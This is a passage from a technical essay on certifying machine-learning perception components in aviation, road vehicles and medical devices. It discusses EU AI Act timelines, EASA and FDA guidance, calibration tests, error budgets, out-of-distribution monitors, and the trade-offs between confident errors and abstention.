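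These articles apply directly to many medical devices. For aircraft and type-approved cars, the AI Act instead requires the EU to take the same requirements into account when it writes rules for those sectors. Article 108 does this for aviation, and EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response. The AI Act will therefore affect aircraft makers mainly through EASA's rules.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for its rules on high-risk uses such as recruitment and the control of electricity supply, and 2 August 2027 for its rules on AI in regulated products. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, partly because the supporting technical standards were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026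 and sent the proposal back for negotiation. In May, the Commission was still consulting on how to decide which systems are high-risk, according to Digital Watch's *EU publishes draft guidance on high-risk AI classification under AI Act* (2026).

As of December 2026, Articles 13 to 15 do not yet apply to AI in regulated products under either timetable. They do apply to systems in the earlier group, unless the postponement became law before August 2026.

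### Standards for measuring uncertainty

Engineers in other fields have long had shared terms for uncertainty. Cima and colleagues use the international guide ISO/IEC 98-3, which defines the uncertainty of a measurement as the spread of values that could reasonably be attributed to the thing measured. The guide divides methods for evaluating uncertainty into Type A, which use statistics on repeated measurements, and Type B, which use any other information.

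A Type A method, applied carelessly to a neural network, makes the network appear perfectly certain, because a fixed network returns the same answer every time it receives the same image. Cima and colleagues suggest ways to introduce variation, such as using successive video frames, adding noise to the image or running several networks. Like the repeated measurements in the FDA's draft guidance, these methods show how stable an answer is, not whether it is correct.

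DIN SPEC 92005, a German document from 2024, deals specifically with uncertainty quantification in machine learning. It provides common terms and guidance for developers on choosing and using quantification methods. A DIN SPEC is written by a consortium, which works faster than a full standards committee and does not need the same broad consensus. ISO and IEC are developing an international technical specification on the subject, TS 25223.

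Such documents are voluntary by themselves, like ISO 21448 for road vehicles. They could still matter under the AI Act, because a provider who follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. If the standards on accuracy and robustness included a calibration test, most providers would probably run it even though the Act does not mention one.

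### What each text asks for

NPA 2025-07, proposed Issue 03 and ED-324 can all still change. The texts with settled wording compare as follows:

| Text | Calibration measure | Threshold | Test under shift | Monitor | Disclosure to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA Issue 02 (guidance) | Asks for a level of confidence but names no measure | Applicant specifies it | Yes, including OOD inputs; no set test | Yes, for inputs, outputs and confidence | Yes, unsafe conditions and how to respond |
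| FAA roadmap (plan) | No | No | No | No | No |
| AI Act, Articles 13 to 15 (law) | No, only accuracy measures | No number | Requires resilience; no set test | Human oversight; automatic monitor optional | Yes, accuracy and what affects it |
| DIN SPEC 92005 (voluntary) | Guidance, no legal duty | No legal duty | No legal duty | No legal duty | No legal duty |

Of the four, EASA's guidance is the strictest about monitors, and only the AI Act is law. Neither requires applicants to show that scores match outcomes. The FDA's draft guidance comes slightly closer by listing calibration plots among suitable tests. The road standards let the developer choose the measure.

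### Should the rules contain a number?

The main argument for leaving thresholds to each application is that the same error has different consequences in different systems. Aviation rules already set numerical targets for large aircraft, but these apply to failures of the aircraft's functions. A hazardous failure may occur no more than about once in 10 million flight hours, and a catastrophic one no more than about once in a billion. In the hazard analysis by Cima and colleagues, an unannounced loss of traffic detection on a collision course is hazardous if the system advises a pilot and catastrophic if the aircraft flies itself. The same detector would have to be a hundred times more reliable in the second case, so a single limit would be too strict for one aircraft or too lax for the other.

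EASA (2026) makes this case in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. It calls proportionality a "cornerstone" and wants the effort to match both the risk and the degree of reliance on the system. Some components do not need a confidence score. For example, the collision-avoidance networks of Christensen and colleagues come with a complete list of their errors on the grid of flight situations, so a compulsory calibration test would add work without making them safer.

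A fixed number could also entrench a poor measure. A limit on the expected calibration error (ECE), for instance, would give applicants an incentive to add easy images to the test set. The mixed results of the MLEAP project suggest it is too early to prescribe one method for every kind of data.

However, an applicant who chooses the measure, the test data and the limit can choose a favourable combination. If one company reported an ECE of 0.01 on clear days and another a confident-error rate of 0.5% in fog, an assessor could not tell which detector was safer, and the company that tested in fog would look worse for it. Large authorities may have the staff to question such figures, but smaller ones often depend on common standards. EASA asks its counterparts to consider what expertise and test evidence they need for effective oversight.

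According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, argues that calling a system "AI" does not justify a lower level of control or understanding. Authorities routinely expect makers of conventional instruments to show how far a reading can be from the true value. If a network is a sensor, there seems to be little reason to exempt its confidence score from the same expectation.

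The arguments for flexibility are convincing when applied to the limit, but they are much weaker reasons to leave open whether anyone must compare scores with outcomes when a system acts on those scores. That comparison takes little work once a labelled test set exists, and it is useful whatever limit the assessor later applies.

Numerical limits may later become practical for some functions. US rules allow an altimeter an error of 20 feet at sea level, and regulators were able to set that number because nearly all aircraft use altimeters for the same purpose. If many aircraft use camera-based neural networks for one well-defined task, such as detecting traffic within a given distance, authorities could agree on test conditions and the highest acceptable rate of confident errors.

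## What evidence about uncertainty a certifier should demand

Until authorities agree on such limits, a certifier has to decide case by case what evidence to ask for. In 2021, Tambon and colleagues reported that no certification method for machine-learning software existed, and that the forerunner of ISO 21448 set no strict criteria for uncertainty or for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Regulators and researchers have since asked for parts of what a certifier needs, and a certifier can infer the rest from the evidence on models, monitors and people.

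| Request | Who already asks for something similar | What goes further, by inference |
|---|---|---|
| What the score means and which decisions use it | Cima and colleagues want a calibration analysis, especially if tracking software uses the scores | A complete list of those decisions |
| Calibration in each operating condition | The FDA's draft lists calibration plots and recommends results by subgroup | Doing both at once |
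| Confident-error rate | Bloomfield and colleagues want requirements to specify it | A 95% upper bound for each condition |
| Tests under realistic shift | EASA's guidance covers OOD inputs but sets no test | Shifts taken from the places and seasons of planned use |
| The monitor's misses and false alarms | NHTSA asked Tesla for both | Separate figures for fog, glare and dust |
| Users' responses | The FDA usually expects studies of readers with and without a device | A test on the model's confident errors |
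| Limits in service | EASA wants manufacturers to detect drift in operational data | Numbers, agreed before approval, that trigger a review |

### What the score means and which decisions use it

The applicant should state what a confidence score of 0.97 means. It may be a raw softmax output that nobody has compared with outcomes, a calibrated estimate that about 97% of such outputs are correct, or a cautious lower bound on that percentage. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) describes an "uncertainty wrapper", software that sorts inputs into groups and estimates how often the model is wrong in each. If the model made 12 errors on 400 test images in one group, the observed error rate is 3%, but the wrapper can instead report the 95% upper confidence bound, which is nearly 5%. That bound holds only if the test images represent the intended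 use.

The applicant should also list every decision that depends on the model's output, because different decisions need different evidence. A decision made by a fixed threshold requires a confident-error rate, software that combines camera and radar data requires scores that are calibrated over their whole range, and a score shown on a screen must be tested with users. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, NASA, 2024) calls for analyses that relate each performance measure to the requirements of the component and of the larger system, and notes that such measures do not readily relate to safety objectives.

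For the Uber car in Tempe, the list would have included the rule that erased an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed. A reviewer could then have asked, before the crash, why an uncertain label had the same effect as a certain one.

### Passing a test and proving a bound

Someone has to judge whether a model's score on a calibration measure, such as the expected calibration error (ECE), is good enough. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) instead proposes statistical tests that accept or reject the model, with a known risk of rejecting a good one. The recipes cover models that predict a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, with a stated spread. The simplest recipe counts how often the outcome falls where the model predicted, and it also works for a claim about a classifier.

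Suppose a developer claims that a model is right 99% of the time, and a tester checks 500 independent cases. If the claim is true, the tester should find about 5 errors, with about a 7% chance of finding nine or more and about a 3% chance of finding ten or more. The tester therefore needs to find at least ten errors to reject the claim at the 5% level.

Nine errors in 500 cases is an error rate of 1.8%, with a 95% upper bound of 3.1%. The model has therefore passed a test of 99% accuracy even though its result is compatible with 97%. A certifier who wants proof that the error rate is at most 1% has to accept the model only if the upper bound is below 1%, which allows at most one error in 500 cases.

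| | Reject only if the data contradict the claim | Accept only if the data prove the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Errors allowed in 500 cases | 9 | 1 |
| Chance of passing if the true error rate is 0.5% | over 99% | 29% |
| if it is 1% | 93% | 4% |
| if it is 2% | 46% | under 0.1% |
| if it is 3% | 7% | under 0.1% |

Under the lenient rule, a model with twice the claimed error rate passes almost half the time. The strict rule usually fails a model even when its error rate is half the allowed maximum.

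Under the lenient rule, a developer also has a better chance of passing in difficult conditions by collecting less data from them. If 25 of the 500 cases show fog, one error among them is not enough to reject the 99% claim, although the true error rate in fog could be as high as 18%. Under the strict rule, 25 cases are too few to pass, even with no errors. Valentin's tests are useful for finding overconfidence, but a safety case that relies on a low error rate also needs the upper bound on that rate.

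### One-sided tests and tolerances

An ordinary calibration test rejects a model whose stated uncertainty is too small or too large. For safety, Valentin recommends a one-sided test that rejects only overconfidence. If a model gives ranges that should contain the true value 95% of the time, it fails the test only when too few true values fall inside them.

He also checks all such ranges together, from narrow to wide. With N forecasts and a 5% risk of rejecting a good model, the model passes if, at every level,

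share of values inside the range ≥ stated level − √(ln(20) / (2N)) − tolerance

Valentin applied this to a year of daily temperature forecasts. The square root is 0.064 for 365 forecasts, and the model passed even with a tolerance of zero. A two-sided test on the same forecasts rejected the model because its predictions were slightly biased. Valentin considers both results legitimate, since a forecaster would want to remove the bias, while a safety engineer mainly needs to know that the stated ranges are wide enough.

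A certifier should be careful with this test because its allowance of 0.064 is the same at every level. The 95% range could miss 41 of the 365 values and still pass, although a calibrated model would miss about 18. A simple count at the 95% level would reject the model at about 26 misses. In Valentin's own comparison, separate counts at 18 levels did reject the weather model, mainly because of the wide ranges. Wide ranges matter most for safety, since a value outside them is a large surprise. Reducing the allowance to 0.01 would take about 15,000 forecasts.

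The one-sided test is also weak at detecting bias. If every prediction is too high by half the stated spread, the 95% range still contains about 92% of the values. Such a bias may be harmless in temperature predictions, but an aircraft that always overestimates its distance from an obstacle is in danger, so the certifier should ask for a separate test of bias.

Given enough data, a test will reject any real model for a deviation too small to matter, so Valentin lets engineers set a tolerance, which is the shortfall they will accept, typically between 0.01 and 0.05. Such values suit a range that should contain 80% of outcomes, but not a claim of 99%, where a tolerance of 0.01 doubles the permitted errors and 0.05 multiplies them by six. For high scores, it makes more sense to state the tolerance as a multiple of the error rate, for example "no more than 1.2 times the claimed rate".

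A model that passes may still be overconfident where it reports low uncertainty and underconfident elsewhere, so that the errors cancel. Valentin calls this the worst failure for safety and recommends sorting the predictions into three to ten groups by their stated uncertainty and testing each group separately. A certifier also needs separate results for operating conditions such as fog and clear weather, because predictions with similar stated uncertainty can still come from both good and bad weather.

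### Offline and online checks

All these tests are offline checks, in which the tester fixes the number of cases beforehand and decides once. An operator who repeated such a test every day until it failed would eventually reject a good model by chance. For continuous checks, Valentin uses e-values, which measure the accumulated evidence against a claim. For a claimed accuracy of 99%, with 97% as the alternative to detect, the procedure is:

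1. Start with the number 1.
2. After each error, multiply by 0.03/0.01, which is 3.
3. After each correct output, multiply by 0.97/0.99, which is about 0.98.
4. Raise an alarm if the number exceeds 20.

If the claim is true, the number has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding 20, however often someone checks it. If the true error rate is 3%, the number typically exceeds 20 within a few hundred outputs.

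If the alternative is poorly chosen, the alarm may never come even though the claim is false. For example, the number tends to shrink if the true error rate is 1.5%. A long period of good performance also delays the alarm. After 1,000 outputs with an error rate of 1%, the number is typically about 0.0001. If the error rate then rises to 3%, the alarm takes about four times as long as it would from a fresh start. The operator can restart the count every month, but each restart adds another 5% risk of a false alarm.

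Valentin tested an online check on a simulated robot that estimates its position without accounting for a slow drift. He ran 20 simulations of 500 steps at each of three drift speeds. The check raised an alarm in none of the runs at half the normal drift, 3 at normal drift and 9 at double. He suggests that a certifier could cite these results as evidence of the check's sensitivity. They show that more drift leads to more alarms, but the check raised no alarm in 11 of the 20 runs at double drift, so it would be a weak safeguard on its own.

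An online check also needs the right answer for each output, which a hospital often learns within days but a car may never learn.

### Does the threshold still work in the rain?

Developers usually choose a confidence threshold on one set of data and then use it everywhere. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) tested whether that works for lidar-based car detectors. Each detector consisted of four networks, and the system rejected a detection if the networks disagreed too much about the car's position or were not confident enough that the car existed. The threshold had to limit the share of accepted detections that were wrong, averaged over frames.

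For each threshold, they calculated a range for this share in the new condition and reached one of three verdicts:

- The threshold meets the limit there if the whole range is below the limit.
- It fails if the whole range is above the limit.
- The result is undetermined if the range includes the limit, and engineers should treat the condition as unverified.

A certifier could adopt this scheme directly. It avoids the weakness of the 500-case test, because too little data gives a result of "undetermined" rather than a pass.

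Patel and Jung applied thresholds set under one condition to another, switching between near and far objects, between clear weather and rain, and between two public collections of driving recordings, KITTI and nuScenes. In one test, which set a 10% limit on the share of wrong detections among those accepted, that share rose from 9% in clear weather to 17% in rain, while the area under the curve (AUC) rose from 84% to 86%. An applicant who reported only the AUC would have concluded that the detector works well in rain. The test included only 24 rain recordings, which also differed from the clear-weather ones in location and traffic, so rain itself may not have caused the increase in wrong detections.

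The verdicts depend heavily on what counts as one independent observation. Frames from the same drive are not independent, because they show the same cars from nearly the same place. Patel and Jung got a clear verdict in 168 of 240 tests when they counted each frame as an observation, but in only 5 when they counted each recording as one. None of those 5 concerned a limit as strict as 1%. For a 1% limit, a developer needs at least 299 error-free recordings in each condition to choose the threshold and another 368 to test it. The nuScenes validation set has 150 recordings and the KITTI set has 45.

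A certifier should also request the confident-error rate, with an upper bound and the number of independent recordings used to calculate it. *SafeGround* (2026) calculates an exact bound on the share of errors among accepted outputs for models that locate items on a computer screen. Like the guarantee of conformal prediction, a bound of this kind calculated in clear weather does not carry over to rain.

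If a safety case relies on results from several conditions, the permitted risk of a wrong verdict has to cover all of them together. Dividing that risk among ten conditions raises the minimum number of test recordings per condition from 368 to 597. In return, the results still hold on a foggier coast, provided the fog there resembles the fog in the recordings.

### An error budget for an obstacle detector

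Tests in known conditions leave out inputs unlike anything in the development data. Consider a hypothetical obstacle detector for which 1% of inputs in service are out-of-distribution. Its runtime monitor misses 20% of these, and the detector makes a confident error on 30% of those missed. Confident errors on familiar inputs make up 1 in 10,000 of all inputs.

| Source of confident errors | Calculation | Per 10,000 inputs |
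|---|---|---|
| OOD inputs that the monitor misses | 0.01 × 0.20 × 0.30 | 6 |
| Familiar inputs | Ordinary test | 1 |
| Total | | 7 |

An ordinary test, with images from the same source as the training data, would find only the 1 in 10,000, but the true rate is seven times as high. The budget also shows that halving the share of OOD inputs that the monitor misses would lower the total from 7 in 10,000 to 4, while making the network ten times better on familiar inputs would lower it only to 6.1.

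Each number in the budget needs evidence. Suppose the applicant collects 100 OOD images, of which the monitor misses 20, and the detector makes confident errors on 6 of those. The estimate is again 6 per 10,000 inputs, but 6 errors in 100 images could come from a true rate of up to 11.5%, which gives a bound of 11.5 per 10,000. If the limit is 10, the applicant has not shown that the detector meets it. With 1,000 OOD images and 60 confident errors, the bound falls to 7.4, and the detector passes with 1 added for familiar inputs. (A strict assessor would replace that 1, and the 1% share of OOD inputs, with upper bounds too.)

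A joint test like this is better than multiplying two separately measured rates, because the monitor and the detector may fail on the same images.

The choice of out-of-distribution (OOD) images matters more than their number. Random noise is easy to detect, so a monitor tested on it will look better than it is. The applicant should use images of things that vehicles have encountered or plausibly could, such as overturned trailers, and explain how it found them. Some types of OOD image should remain unknown to the developers until the test.

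### What to ask about the monitor

A certifier should ask for a bound on the probability that the monitor is wrong about whether an input lies in a verified region, as *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) proposes. Because this probability combines misses and false alarms, it can hide missed hazards, so the certifier should ask for the two separately, as NHTSA did with Tesla.

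*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) shows how an applicant can control false alarms. The method derives the boundary of the operational design domain (ODD) from recorded conditions, such as combinations of speed and altitude. A new condition counts as inside if it is close enough to the recorded ones. Engineers document beforehand what share of valid conditions they are willing to exclude by mistake, and use separate data to set the boundary accordingly. The paper leaves out neural networks that detect out-of-distribution inputs, because such a network would need its own training, assurance and even ODD.

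This method places every known OOD sample outside the boundary, but it gives no miss rate for unknown ones. It also uses measured conditions, not image content, so an upside-down stop sign on a clear day would count as inside the boundary. The applicant would still have to measure misses in a test like the one with 1,000 images.

The certifier should also ask how long the monitor takes to raise an alarm and how much time the fallback then needs. An alarm one second before impact counts as a success in a table of detections but may be too late to prevent the crash.

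### Evidence that users respond correctly

If the safety case relies on a person to catch the model's confident errors, the applicant should show how often typical users do so in the time available. As with the mammogram readers, testing users without the model could overstate this rate.

Here too, six drivers who each face ten staged errors provide fewer than 60 independent tests, because one inattentive driver may miss all ten. The test with about 30 staged errors described earlier therefore needs about 30 different drivers, who should already be used to the system.

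The same test should record how users respond to warnings and how often they reject correct outputs. The applicant should repeat the test after any significant change to the display, such as Tesla's removal of the warning chime.

### Limits in service

An approval depends on assumptions about the inputs, so the certifier and the applicant should agree beforehand which observations would show that those assumptions no longer hold. They can use the error budget to set a threshold for one such observation, the share of inputs that are OOD. With the bound of 7.4, the hypothetical obstacle detector reaches its limit of 10 per 10,000 when that share rises from 1% to about 1.2%.

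The operator cannot observe that share directly but can count alarms. If the monitor catches 80% of OOD inputs and raises false alarms on 0.5% of familiar ones, the alarm rate rises from about 1.3% to 1.5%. Telling those two rates apart reliably takes tens of thousands of independent inputs, so the warning is slow when the safety margin is small. The operator also cannot use the alarm rate to detect a new type of object that the monitor always misses. To find such objects, the operator has to label a random sample of recordings regularly, including some that raised no alarm.

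To account for changes in the weather, Herd and colleagues weight the estimate for each situation by how often the situation occurs, and update both the estimates and the frequencies from recordings. If fog becomes more common, the overall estimate changes even before the detector makes another error. A certifier should be able to use such updates to end an approval as well as to support it. Kelly (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, likewise argues that confidence in a safety argument has to change during operation, and cites UL 4600's requirement that the evidence itself be valid.

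A new version of the model should trigger a review even if it is more accurate. In Patel and Jung's tests, reusing one trained detector's threshold on another was the only change that clearly broke a 1% limit in every random split of the data, though this result held only when they treated frames as independent. Some system owners may not know that the model has changed, because, as Lee and colleagues point out, many applications depend on language models that another company can update without notice. A safety case that relies on such a model's scores needs either a contract that fixes the version or a calibration check each time the system connects to a new version.

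### Cost and scarce data

The most obvious objection is that this evidence would cost too much to gather. A 1% limit in ten conditions requires at least 667 recordings per condition, or 6,670 in total. At 20 seconds each, as in nuScenes, that is only 37 hours of driving, but the recordings have to come from different places and days, and people have to label them. A limit of 1 in 10,000 requires at least about 67,000 recordings per condition, and few companies could collect that many for every condition they want to include.

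Some of the requests are inexpensive, however. Listing the decisions that use a score requires no new data, and a developer with a labelled test set can calculate calibration by condition in an afternoon. Not knowing what evidence will suffice also costs money. NASA's Neogi (2025), in *Developing AI/ML Components (and their Standards) for Civil Aviation*, lists uneconomically high development costs as one consequence of being unable to establish assurance for AI components. Patel and Jung note that developers can calculate the minimum number of recordings before they start, which is cheaper than driving for a year and then finding that the data are insufficient.

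Evidence about rare conditions is harder to collect. If one drive in 20 meets fog, collecting 368 foggy drives at random takes about 7,360 drives. A developer who looks for fog needs far fewer. This makes fog too common in the overall data but does not distort the result for fog itself. Some events, such as a child running out from behind a bus, are too rare and too dangerous to collect this way. Simulations and staged tests with dummies can reveal failures, but they prove a low failure rate only if the applicant can show that the simulations and tests resemble real conditions.

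If the data are still insufficient, the certifier can approve a narrower use. The system might have to stay out of fog, or drive slowly enough to stop for anything a simpler sensor detects. Either restriction is easier to defend than assuming the confidence score works as well in fog as in sunshine.

### Optimising for the metric

Developers who know the test will work towards it, and some measures are easy to satisfy without making the system safer. Chidambaram and Ge (2024) show this in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* by replacing all of a popular image classifier's confidence scores with one constant, the accuracy they had measured on separate images.

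| | Original scores | Temperature scaling | One constant score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.1% | 85.1% | 85.1% |
| ECE | 0.094 | 0.026 | 0.002 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.65 | 0.57 | 1.45 |

The constant score has a far better ECE than a real correction, although it contains no information about which outputs are wrong. Chidambaram and Ge recommend always reporting a measure such as cross-entropy alongside ECE. Such a measure exposes the trick, as would the confident-error rate.

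A developer can also game a sound measure by testing repeatedly. If ten versions of a model all have a true error rate of 3%, and each is tested on a new sample of 500 cases under the lenient rule, the chance that at least one passes is about 50%. Patel and Jung recorded and dated their limits and predictions before computing any results at their main limits. A certifier can require the same from an applicant, ask how many versions the applicant tested, and have an independent body keep the final test data.

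### Excessive abstention

A strict limit on confident errors encourages developers to make the system reject more outputs. In the tests by Patel and Jung, thresholds that still met the 1% limit in a new condition accepted at most 29% of the correct detections. The detector for nuScenes found only 40% of the labelled cars before any threshold was applied, so at that rate about 12% of the cars would reach the path-planning software. Some thresholds met the limit by accepting almost nothing, because a frame with no accepted detections counts as error-free.

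For a detector, rejecting an output can mean ignoring a real car. Patel and Jung therefore call for a second target, a minimum share of labelled cars that reach the planning software, tested in the same conditions. Other systems hand rejected cases to a fallback, which carries its own risk. Suppose one confident error in 1,000 leads to a crash, and one emergency stop in 100,000 leads to a rear-end collision:

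| Per 10,000 inputs | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Confident errors | 10 | 5 |
| Emergency stops | 100 | 1,000 |
| Expected crashes from errors | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| Expected crashes from stops | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| Total | 0.011 | 0.015 |

The higher threshold halves the confident errors but makes the vehicle more dangerous, which is a good reason not to demand the lowest possible confident-error rate. The certifier should ask for both rates at several thresholds, along with the estimated harm from each, so that the applicant has to justify its choice of threshold.

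### Should a score earn any safety credit?

A more radical position is to give scores no credit. The safety case would then count every error as if the system acted on it. In the first example of 1,000 images, it would count 180 errors instead of the 80 that pass the threshold. Protection would have to come from other parts of the system, such as the monitor and assured fallback that Agogino and colleagues describe for components without sufficient assurance.

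One advantage of this position is that the safety argument no longer depends on a score that can be wrong in fog or change with the next version. Another is that developers can use scores freely to improve performance. If a vehicle can meet its target this way, the certifier can drop the requests needed only to justify the threshold.

The score could still cause harm because other software and people may rely on it. The certifier would still need a list of the decisions that rely on the score and a test of each one that could contribute to an accident.

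A certifier who refuses all credit can also discard a measured benefit. In the experiment by Henne and colleagues, a threshold reduced confident errors from almost 12% of images to 2%. Ignoring that result would mean treating the systems with and without the threshold alike, although the one without it acts on about six times as many errors. A pedestrian detector may also have no alternative protection.

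A more practical rule is for the certifier to give credit only for the upper bound of the confident-error rate that the applicant has demonstrated, and only in the conditions tested. If a threshold stops most errors in clear weather but nobody has tested it in fog, the safety case should assume that it stops none in fog.
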